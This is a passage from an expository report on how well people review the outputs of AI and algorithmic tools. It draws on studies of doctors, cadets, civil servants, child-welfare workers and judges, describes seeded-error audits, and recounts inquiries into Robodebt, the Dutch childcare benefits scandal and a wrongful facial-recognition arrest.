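In Kim and colleagues' research, described earlier, links to sources looked more promising than explanations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested such links with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, the doctor saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts and cites them. The doctor then judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

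Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question thought that at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

The table shows what doctors did when they and CORA had given different answers and one of them was right.

| Doctor's view of the citations | Accepted CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
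|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A citation that seemed to support a wrong answer was therefore dangerous. Doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they saw such a citation. The numbers are small, and the doctors' opinions of the citations were not assigned at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read the citation more generously, even though Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge the two separately.

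Most of the lost accuracy came from doctors rejecting CORA's correct answers. Across the 219 disagreements in the table, doctors ended up right in 141, but they would have been right in 171 if they had always accepted CORA's answer. Even when no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, it was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements. The counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, which is better than the doctors did with its help. *AI Consilium* describes a similar result from a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. AI helped doctors whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but neither arrangement clearly outperformed the AI alone.

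CORA's advantage is no reason for doctors to stop checking its answers, since exam questions leave out much of what doctors learn from examining a patient. But it does suggest that a general warning against trusting citations would be too broad. The doctors needed to distinguish citations that supported an answer from those that only discussed the same subject, and some would have needed to know the subject better to do so. CORA answered these questions using Llama 4 Scout, an openly available model from 2025. A stronger model would give fewer wrong answers, but doctors would also have fewer chances to learn to recognise misleading citations.

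*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians made both kinds of error with the same system, sometimes trusting incorrect outputs and sometimes distrusting correct ones. Both problems were less severe with an "agentic" version of the model than with a version that only reasoned to an answer. When physicians rejected the agentic version's reasoning as circular or invented, they also rejected the final output in 49 of 50 cases, which suggests they were using the reasoning to judge the answer.

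Nearly all of these results come from written cases, as does most randomised evidence on diagnosis with language models, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026). A doctor reading a written case cannot ask the patient a further question that might expose a wrong suggestion, but she is also not rushed by other patients waiting.

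*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a study with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied from the chatbot. Notes by doctors with its help were practically indistinguishable from notes by doctors without it. This is some reassurance that doctors do not simply adopt whatever a chatbot writes, but the researchers compared general patterns in the notes and could have missed a few wrong suggestions that doctors had accepted.

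### Cadets and civilians

Research on soldiers allows a comparison between AI and human advice, which bears on Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The cadets receive military training and take courses that cover AI and its responsible use.

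Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. They gave a first answer, saw advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. In some rounds, participants got no advice.

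Kahn and colleagues looked at the five easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to check the advice. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those where the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

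Cadets and civilians each changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI as after advice from a human. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while civilians responded about equally to both descriptions. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right in this experiment, but a well-tested system usually deserves more trust outside it.

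Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may have helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and mostly before ChatGPT was released. The cadets were also more likely to study science or engineering, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the civilians.

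Another doubt is that the cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they were better at recognising aircraft, or took the exercise more seriously, rather than because they understood AI. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while civilians identified only 52%, little better than chance. Someone who can't do the task has good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores, but five aircraft give only a rough measure of a person's skill.

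Kahn and colleagues also report that the groups rejected right AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept right advice. But these figures are not false rejection rates, because they count any unchanged answer as a rejection and appear to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. About half of the advice was right, so rejecting right advice in 44.4% of all trials would mean rejecting nearly nine tenths of it. Judging by their practice scores, though, most cadets had probably identified the aircraft correctly at first and had no reason to change their answer.

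Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

About half of the advice was wrong, as in the Lahore trials. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Cadets and doctors who see a system fail in half of cases may therefore be more alert than they would be with a reliable one. Experiments like these can overstate the average harm from errors, because the system makes so many, and still understate how often a professional would miss one.

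### Civil servants and stereotypes

Officials can also be sceptical in some people's cases but not others', following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) call this "selective adherence" in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, and tested for it and for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. The first two involved 605 and 904 citizens, who can serve on Dutch school boards without professional qualifications, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants.

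Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

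Most people relied on the written evaluation. In the first experiment, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In the second, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was significant. The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants (4.8% against 8.6%).

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert and found no general tendency to do so. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's suspicion that the source matters less than people assume. But the experiments do not show that officials rely on algorithms correctly, because no teacher was objectively the right one to dismiss. Participants who believed the claim of 95% accuracy might have had reason to follow the score more often than they did. Each participant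 made only one such decision, with a written evaluation beside the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials who use an accurate system every day may come to defer to it more.

To test for selective adherence, the researchers gave the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among people of Moroccan descent. In the second experiment, 12.3% of participants of Dutch descent (about 47 people) dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6% (about 35 people) when she had a Dutch one. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction.

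The evidence is weaker still for advice from an algorithm. The name made a difference of only one percentage point when the scores came from an algorithm (11.6% against 10.6%), compared with almost seven points when they came from consultants (12.9% against 6.2%). The gap between these effects could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that algorithms reduce the bias. It also gives no sign that algorithms make the bias worse, although Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted that they would.

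Among civil servants the pattern was reversed, with 5.0% dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3% dismissing the one with the Dutch name. They took part in February 2021, weeks after a scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on childcare benefits brought down the Dutch government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. Consistent with this, civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms were not significantly less likely than the consultants to follow the algorithm. Some participants may instead have wanted to appear unprejudiced, particularly because they belonged to a survey panel linked to the government.

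If the scandal changed their decisions, it did so without a course or a new procedure. It may also have made them too sceptical in some cases, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

In any test of reviewers, an average can hide selective adherence. The benefits officer who catches 60% of wrong flags might catch 70% of those on claimants with Dutch names and 50% of those on an equal number with Moroccan names. An agency could check by putting the same wrong flag on files that are identical except for the claimant's name. It would need to do the same with correct flags, in case she was letting through more real frauds by one group than by the other.

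## Records of working systems and tests of their reviewers

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew which outputs were wrong because they had planned the errors. An agency rarely knows this about its own cases, and it could hardly show its staff false scores for real children as a test. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, staff did see false scores for real children because of a software fault.

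### A fault in Allegheny County

Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of items from official records into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, a worker could still close the report with a supervisor's approval.

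For some families, the software misread items in the records as zeros and so displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Workers investigated 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They therefore rejected 43% of the wrong labels and fewer than 34% of the right ones, which suggests a limited ability to tell them apart.

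Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have received the mandatory label whatever score appeared, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

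The workers may not have noticed any fault. Someone who reads the file and gives the score little weight will tend to agree with the correct score, since it comes from the same file. But the workers did not ignore the tool altogether. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% of similar reports before.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the original records, which held the correct information. The workers had also learned to do the job without a score, and newcomers who had always had one might do worse. Most of the errors were small, and the study examined past decisions, so it cannot show which factor protected the workers.

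"Wrong" also means only that the displayed score differed from the one the tool should have produced. At the time, that score was the higher of two predictions, one of removal from home and one of another report to the hotline. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department explains that later versions dropped the second prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A worker who ignored a correctly calculated score for that reason would have been using good judgment, but would be recorded as making a mistake under this definition.

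### What an override rate leaves out

Most agencies have no recalculated scores to compare with. They know only how often their staff override the tool, which is a very poor measure of how well those staff review. The careful officer from the benefits example, who rejects 60% of wrong flags and 5% of right ones, overrides about 302 of the 585 flags, or 52%, while an officer who tosses a coin overrides 50%.

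Low override rates are just as ambiguous. If 99% of a tool's flags were right, a perfect reviewer would override 1% of them, but so would a reviewer who rejected one flag in a hundred at random. A fall in the rate could mean that the tool has improved or that its reviewers have stopped reading the files.

Even when a reviewer agrees with a tool, the tool may have had little to do with the decision. Two randomised trials in American courts show this, because the researchers recorded the tool's recommendation in every case but showed it to judges in only about half. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation to release the defendant without bail or to set conditions such as cash bail.

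In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 in four Utah counties. The table gives the share of all cases in which the judge's decision differed from the recommendation.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
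| Wisconsin: judge stricter | 9% | 7% |
| Wisconsin: judge more lenient | 21% | 17% |
| Wisconsin: total | 30% | 24% |
| Utah: judge stricter | 53% | 46% |
| Utah: judge more lenient | 5% | 6% |
| Utah: total | 58% | 52% |

In both places, showing judges the recommendation reduced disagreement by only about six percentage points. In Wisconsin, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations 76% of the time when the judge saw them and 70% of the time when they were hidden, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. Someone who saw only the decisions made with the tool might conclude that the judge followed it 76% of the time.

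The direction of disagreement also differed, with Utah judges much stricter than the recommendations and the Wisconsin judge more lenient. When Utah judges could see that the tool recommended release, they still demanded bail in about 72% of cases. An override rate therefore reflects local practice and the local formula as well as how carefully reviewers check the recommendations.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

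To judge an override, an agency has to find out what happened afterwards, but it can often do this for only some decisions. If a judge releases a defendant, the court will learn whether the police arrest him again, but if the judge demands bail and he stays in jail, nobody learns what he would have done outside. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

The benefits agency has the same problem. If it investigates each flag the officer upholds and pays the claims whose flags she rejects, it will find the honest claimants she wrongly suspected but not the frauds she let through. Her record would improve if she upheld fewer flags.

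Random assignment partly solves this problem, as Ben-Michael and colleagues show in the version of their paper published in 2025. Suppose judges without a tool release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and police rearrest 140 of those released. Judges with the tool release 710 of another 1,000, and police rearrest 130. The judges without the tool release 560 people who are not rearrested, and the judges with it release 580.

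Because defendants were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Per 1,000 cases, the judges with the tool released 20 more of these people, so they must have demanded bail unnecessarily from 20 fewer. They also released ten fewer people whom the police later rearrested. Altogether they made 30 fewer mistakes, although nobody knows the total for either group.

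Ben-Michael and colleagues did this calculation for Wisconsin and found that the recommendations had not significantly improved the judge's accuracy. Following the recommendations automatically would have been worse, mainly because it would have led to more unnecessary bail. The judge was therefore right to keep departing from the tool. The analysis used interim data from a single county, so other judges might do better or worse.

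The calculation also counts a mistake whenever a judge demands bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble, or releases someone who would not. Imai and colleagues point out that this leaves out the effect of bail on what defendants do. Some would commit a new crime only if released, some would do so whatever the judge decided, and some might do so only because of the bail. A risk score treats the first two groups alike, although bail would prevent crimes only in the first.

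In Utah, the verdict on the tool therefore depended on how much weight the researchers gave to each harm. Judges who saw the tool demanded bail less often, so the more harmful the researchers assumed bail to be, the more often decisions made with the tool rated better. Under other assumptions, the comparison was inconclusive or favoured judges without the tool. The estimates also assume that the researchers saw everything the judges saw. That is plausible in Utah, where judges decide from written files without a hearing, but would not be in a courtroom where the judge can watch and question the defendant.

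### Overrides with another purpose

Officials may also depart from a score because they have goals other than accurate prediction. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies sentencing in Virginia, where a risk score identifies nonviolent offenders whom judges might divert from prison or jail. Judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders the guidelines recommended for diversion. The score still influenced them, since offenders who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it.

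Young offenders tended to have high scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime, but judges often treated them leniently, following a long tradition of holding young people less responsible for what they do. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had always followed it. A court might count this leniency as error if it wanted only to prevent crime, but as good sentencing if it also cared about blame.

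The tool produced no robust fall in reoffending, and judges appeared to use it less over time. In the version of the study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac again concluded that the judges' systematic departures suggested they had other objectives. *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre (2026), likewise finds that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

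A reviewer's other objectives do not justify every override. Judges in Virginia were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores. At least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes when predicting whether defendants will misbehave before trial, according to a Courthouse News report on research by Ashesh Rambachan. An agency could ask reviewers to record a reason for each override and then check whether they apply those reasons consistently. For example, an officer who rejects flags because "wages are seasonal" should do so for all seasonal workers with similar records.

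### Two trials in child protection

In a Colorado trial covering 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) found that a tool could improve decisions without making people follow its scores more often. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen half of the families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

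Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. (An earlier version by Grimon and Mills gave 29%.) A broader index of hospital visits that may indicate abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just significant at the 5% level. Hospital records are an imperfect measure of maltreatment, but the teams did not produce them, so the improvement is not just a change in how social workers described families.

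The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and having it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. But they seem to have chosen better which of those children to investigate. When teams did not have the score, uninvestigated children who scored 20 went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with about 0.1 when teams had it. There were few such children and the difference was significant only at the 10% level, but the result illustrates how the quality of overrides can change while their number stays the same.

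The tool used the family's history but not the new allegation, so the teams had to assess the allegation themselves. They heard it in full before they looked at the score. Before the trial, they had also practised on examples where the history and the allegation suggested different decisions. In one, the child had no history, but the law required the teams to investigate because there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse. Their notes suggest that they used the score to put the allegation in context. When they had the score, they wrote more about who had custody, the other children in the home, and what had recently changed.

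The teams may have paid less attention to the probability each score represented. A score of 15 corresponded to a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 to 48%. The screen displayed these probabilities in a corner, but the teams appear to have discussed only the 1-to-20 scores. They did know that the risk rose unevenly along the scale, and an investigation can be worthwhile even when the chance of removal is low.

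Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the tool, this rule would probably not have protected children better than the teams with scores did, though the difference was within the margin of error.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors saw a score beside the usual records. Children at the highest predicted risk then received more services and foster-care placements, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. A later report depends on somebody noticing and reporting a concern, so it is a weaker measure than a hospital admission. Still, both trials found better results, although decisions moved towards the scores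 only in Northampton County, so an agency that rewarded staff for following the tool would have seen no progress in Colorado.

### Second reviews and logs

Few agencies can run a trial on thousands of families, but most could investigate a random sample of their own past decisions. The sample has to include both outputs reviewers accepted and those they rejected.

The careful officer upholds about 283 flags and rejects about 302. Suppose the agency picks 60 at random from each pile and gives them to an experienced investigator, who checks wage records and speaks to the claimant. On average, 42 of the 60 upheld flags will be wrong, along with 59 of the 60 rejected ones. Scaled up to the full piles, the officer upheld about 198 wrong flags and rejected about 297, so she caught about 60% of the wrong flags.

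The same sample gives a much rougher estimate of her false rejection rate. If one of the 60 rejected flags turned out to be a real fraud, the agency would estimate that she had rejected five or six in every hundred correct flags. If three did, it would estimate 15 in every hundred. Since she rejects so few correct flags, the agency would need to check many more of her rejections to distinguish between these rates.

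The investigator should not know what the officer decided, because a person who knows that a colleague upheld a flag may look for reasons to agree. Ideally the investigator would not know the tool's output either, which the agency could arrange by mixing in a random sample of unflagged claims. A second reviewer who has only the same limited file may repeat the first reviewer's mistake, so their agreement is reassuring only if the second has better evidence.

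Logs are easier to collect, since most software can record how long a reviewer spent on a case and which documents she opened. If an officer upheld a flag after 20 seconds without opening the wage record, she can't have checked the flag. But an officer who did open the record may not have read it, and in Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft simulation some students who had looked at every relevant reading still ordered the wrong repair.

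Logs can also be incomplete. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills had reliable timestamps for only 3,754 of the 4,681 children, and some teams may have looked at a score without recording it. Among the cases with reliable timestamps, the tool's benefit was concentrated in the roughly one quarter that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. An agency that judged its teams by speed would have discouraged these longer discussions.

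### Planting errors on purpose

When an airport screener clears a bag, it goes onto the aircraft, usually without anyone opening it to check her decision. A suspicious bag gets a second search, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains, so the airport can count false alarms. From these searches alone, it would learn almost nothing about missed weapons.

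Many airports use software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes this software, which regulators in many countries require. It is supposed to make screeners better at detecting threats, and airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too many.

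An agency could plant seeded errors in a similar way:

1. An analyst takes old flags that a full investigation has proved wrong or right, and changes the names, dates and other identifying details.
2. The analyst adds these files to the officers' ordinary work, a few at a time, and keeps the list secret from the officers and their managers.
3. The payment system holds any decision on a listed file, so that no payment stops and no letter goes out.
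4. The analyst compares the decisions with the known answers, withdraws the files, and shows the officers what they missed.

Suppose the benefits agency has assumed that its officers catch 60% of wrong flags. It plants 200 known wrong flags, and the officers reject 90. Their error-catching rate is therefore 45%, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 52%:

0.45 ± 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.45 ± 0.07

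At that rate, about 272 of the 495 honest claimants who were flagged would still be suspects after review, compared with the 198 the agency had expected. The interval runs from about 238 to 306. It assumes the 200 decisions were independent, so the true uncertainty would be greater if only a handful of officers made them.

The agency also needs to plant correct flags to measure how often officers wrongly reject them. Suppose officers reject 5% of them. The flags that survive review would then cover about 272 honest claimants and 85 fraudulent ones, a ratio of roughly three to one. The agency should stop treating an upheld flag as a finding of fraud and should contact the claimant before it stops a payment.

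The agency should then look at the 110 wrong flags that officers accepted. Suppose the logs show that officers opened the wage record for 80 of the 200 planted files and rejected 60 of those flags, but only 30 of the other 120. The agency could try putting the wage record on the first screen. It should do this for a random half of files and test again, because officers may have opened the record only when something already looked odd. If officers had instead opened the record and still accepted most of the wrong flags, they would more likely need help reading it.

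Simply telling everyone to reject more flags would also let more real frauds through.

A second test with another 200 wrong flags would easily detect an improvement from 45% to 60%, but not one from 45% to 50%. The results are even less precise for individual officers. If ten officers each saw 20 of the planted flags, the plausible range for an officer who rejected nine would be about 26% to 66%, which is far too wide to use for ranking or disciplining officers.

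### Errors that rarely appear

People are more likely to miss something when they rarely meet it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. In breast screening, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, there are only three or four cancers per 1,000 women examined.

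Screeners miss rare targets partly because their threshold for reporting one changes. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people become less willing to say that they see one, so they find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. They also decide more quickly that nothing is there and look at fewer of the objects in each image. A more suspicious attitude might correct the threshold, but it would not help a screener who never looked at the part of the bag containing the target.

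The benefits officer does not have this problem with wrong flags, because 85% of her flags are wrong. She would have it if a new version of the tool were wrong on only one flag in 50. She might then go for days without seeing a wrong flag, and the 45% measured with the old version could be far too optimistic. An agency should therefore test its reviewers again after the tool improves, even though testing may seem least necessary then.

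### Objections to planted cases

Reviewers may recognise a planted case. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, either because of visual flaws in the image or because nobody would pack a bag that way. Officers could likewise spot a planted fraud file by an invented employer or a date that does not fit, and they would then score better on the test than in their ordinary work. The agency can ask a few experienced staff to pick out the planted files from a mixed pile. If they do no better than chance, the files are probably realistic enough. The agency can also compare the officers' test results with those of a blind second review, which uses real cases.

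Even realistic files can be unrepresentative, because the analyst can use only old flags that somebody investigated, and investigators may have chosen the most suspicious claims. If so, the wrong flags in the test would be unusually convincing, and officers would look worse at spotting errors than they are. Using flags from a random follow-up sample would avoid this.

Planted errors also change how often reviewers expect the tool to be wrong. If the agency adds 200 incorrect flags to its 585 real ones, the share of correct flags falls from 15% to 11%, and officers may become more likely to reject flags. Also adding about 36 correct flags would keep the share at 15%, but 36 flags are too few to measure false rejections well. If officers rejected two of the 36, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%, so the agency would have to combine results from several rounds.

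The distortion is much larger with a very accurate tool. If only one flag in 50 were wrong, 585 flags would include about 12 wrong ones, and adding 200 planted errors would raise the share of wrong flags from 2% to 27%. Officers would soon notice that the tool seemed unreliable, and the test would measure how they reviewed a bad tool. The agency could plant 12 errors at a time, but it would need about 17 rounds to reach 200.

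Alternatively, the agency could keep planting errors indefinitely, as airports do, so that reviewers always work under test conditions. This might keep them more alert, but it might also lead them to reject more correct outputs. The evidence that it helps is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve target detection compared with having two people screen each image. If an agency can do only one of these and mainly wants to catch errors, a second reader may be the better choice, although the agency will still need cases with known answers to find out how many errors both readers miss.

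Staff may also see planted cases as a trap. An agency can reduce this risk by announcing the tests in advance, explaining how it will use the results, and reporting them for whole teams. Punishing officers for accepting planted errors would encourage them to reject nearly everything. Because officers don't know which files are planted, one who comes across a strange but genuine claim may assume it is a test and not bother to telephone the claimant. Officers need to know that every file deserves the same check, and managers should treat time spent on planted files as ordinary work. At half an hour each, 200 planted files would take 100 hours, about a third of the time needed to review all 585 real flags.

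## Inquiries into decisions that went wrong

An agency can plant errors to measure how often its reviewers miss them, but it will learn much less about bad decisions that went ahead because a manager, a lawyer or a minister wanted them to. Official inquiries are better suited to examining such decisions because investigators can obtain internal documents and question witnesses. In four cases, from Australia, the Netherlands, the United States and Britain, people misread an output, but this was only part of what went wrong.

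### Averaged income as proof of debt

Robodebt was a scheme the Australian government began in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but officials could misread the output of any model in the same way.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes the method. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly earnings from tax records and averaged them over 26 fortnights. It compared this average with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they did not, it demanded money back.

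Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for her 13 fortnights on benefits. She has earned $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The department would infer that she had hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $13,000 in all. It would be mistaking a yearly average for what she earned in a particular fortnight, even though her tax record and the division are both correct. The scheme reached back to 2010–11, so she might have needed payslips several years old to correct the mistake.

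A gap between the two figures could still have been a reason to ask her employer for payroll records. But the royal commission that examined the scheme wrote that "the notion that averaging without more could prove a debt was unsound", in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, a campaign group. The commission also noted that staff had already reviewed about 20,000 files with such gaps for each year, and had probably found most of the overpayments. A smaller share of the remaining gaps therefore probably reflected real debts.

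Several officials saw problems before the scheme started. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a November 2014 email from David Mason of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. He wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation", because the law required income to be assessed each fortnight. In the Department of Human Services, Tenille Collins had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing it with legal and other experts. Her director, Jason Ryman, shared her reservations but felt he had too little time.

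Lawyers at Social Services reached the same conclusion as Mason that month, but according to LSJ, a legal magazine, there is no evidence that anyone passed their advice to Human Services at the time. In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the departments were preparing the proposal.

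The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have stopped the Robodebt scheme in 2017, but he reported that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled his office. It made this finding on the balance of probabilities and concluded that there was too little admissible evidence to prove a crime. But the royal commission thought that the acting Ombudsman should have doubted the scheme's lawfulness and sought outside legal advice. According to The Canberra Times, it found that his report had given Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy". His investigation was a second review of the scheme, but officials had chosen part of the file he reviewed.

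Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at Human Services, told the royal commission that he too had raised concerns in 2017, but nobody acted on them, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged a $40,000 debt in court, and the department dropped it before a judge could rule on averaging. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that a government solicitor had by then advised that the scheme was probably unlawful, yet it ran for months more. It ended only after the Solicitor-General gave similar advice that September. The government then cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected.

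The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that, when lawyers have advised on whether a proposal needs new legislation, the cabinet paper should state whether the Australian Government Solicitor agrees with them. It also recommended that departments document the basis for their assumptions when they design measures to recover overpayments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on budget papers and on dealings with the Ombudsman, and that these changes "should be sufficient" to prevent similar corrupt conduct. That is a judgement about whether the new rules look adequate, and an auditor could test it by taking past proposals, some with a known legal flaw, and checking whether the new paperwork would bring the flaw to a minister's attention.

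### Risk selection in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority used a model that scored applications for childcare benefit by risk, and staff checked applications with high scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A high score was at most a reason to look at a file, but officials treated thousands of families as fraudsters over missing paperwork or small mistakes.

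The consequences were severe because of how the tax authority and the courts interpreted the law. A parent who received €10,000 towards childcare and could not prove that she had paid €500 of her own share might have had to repay the whole €10,000. A reviewer who understood the risk score perfectly could have cleared the families whose papers were in order, but if she found a receipt missing, she would have been applying the rule correctly by reclaiming everything.

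The scandal is therefore a poor argument for training alone. In 2024 the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, published the report of a parliamentary inquiry. The inquiry covered fraud policy from 1992 to 2021, not just the model, and concluded that all three branches of the state had been "blind" to people and the law. The government said it recognised this description.

Officials disagreed about whether anyone had been free to act differently. The Tweede Kamer's *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2024) records a debate on the inquiry in which a member asked why the agencies applying another strict fraud law said they had no discretion while the ministry insisted they did. A member of the inquiry committee replied that the same dispute had arisen over childcare benefits. If a caseworker believes she has no discretion, her doubts about an output will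 make little difference, even if the ministry would have supported her.

The government set up a compensation scheme for the parents. Progress on the inquiry's wider recommendations is harder to follow. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee reminded the government of its promise to report on them every year, according to the finance ministry memo *Reactie verzoek VC SZW over voortgangsrapportage aanbevelingen PEFD*. The annual reports would only list what ministers had done. To learn whether caseworkers now reject more wrong suspicions, the tax authority would have to re-examine a random sample of their decisions.

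### A face match as identification

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting he had not committed. Facial recognition software compares an image, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and lists people who look similar. The people listed are possible suspects, but the police treated Williams's match as an identification after a witness also picked out his photograph.

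The second step only appeared to be independent evidence. Phil Mayor, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, explains why in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The software usually finds somebody who resembles the culprit, and a witness will tend to pick the photograph that looks most like the person she saw. He calls the result "a rigged lineup".

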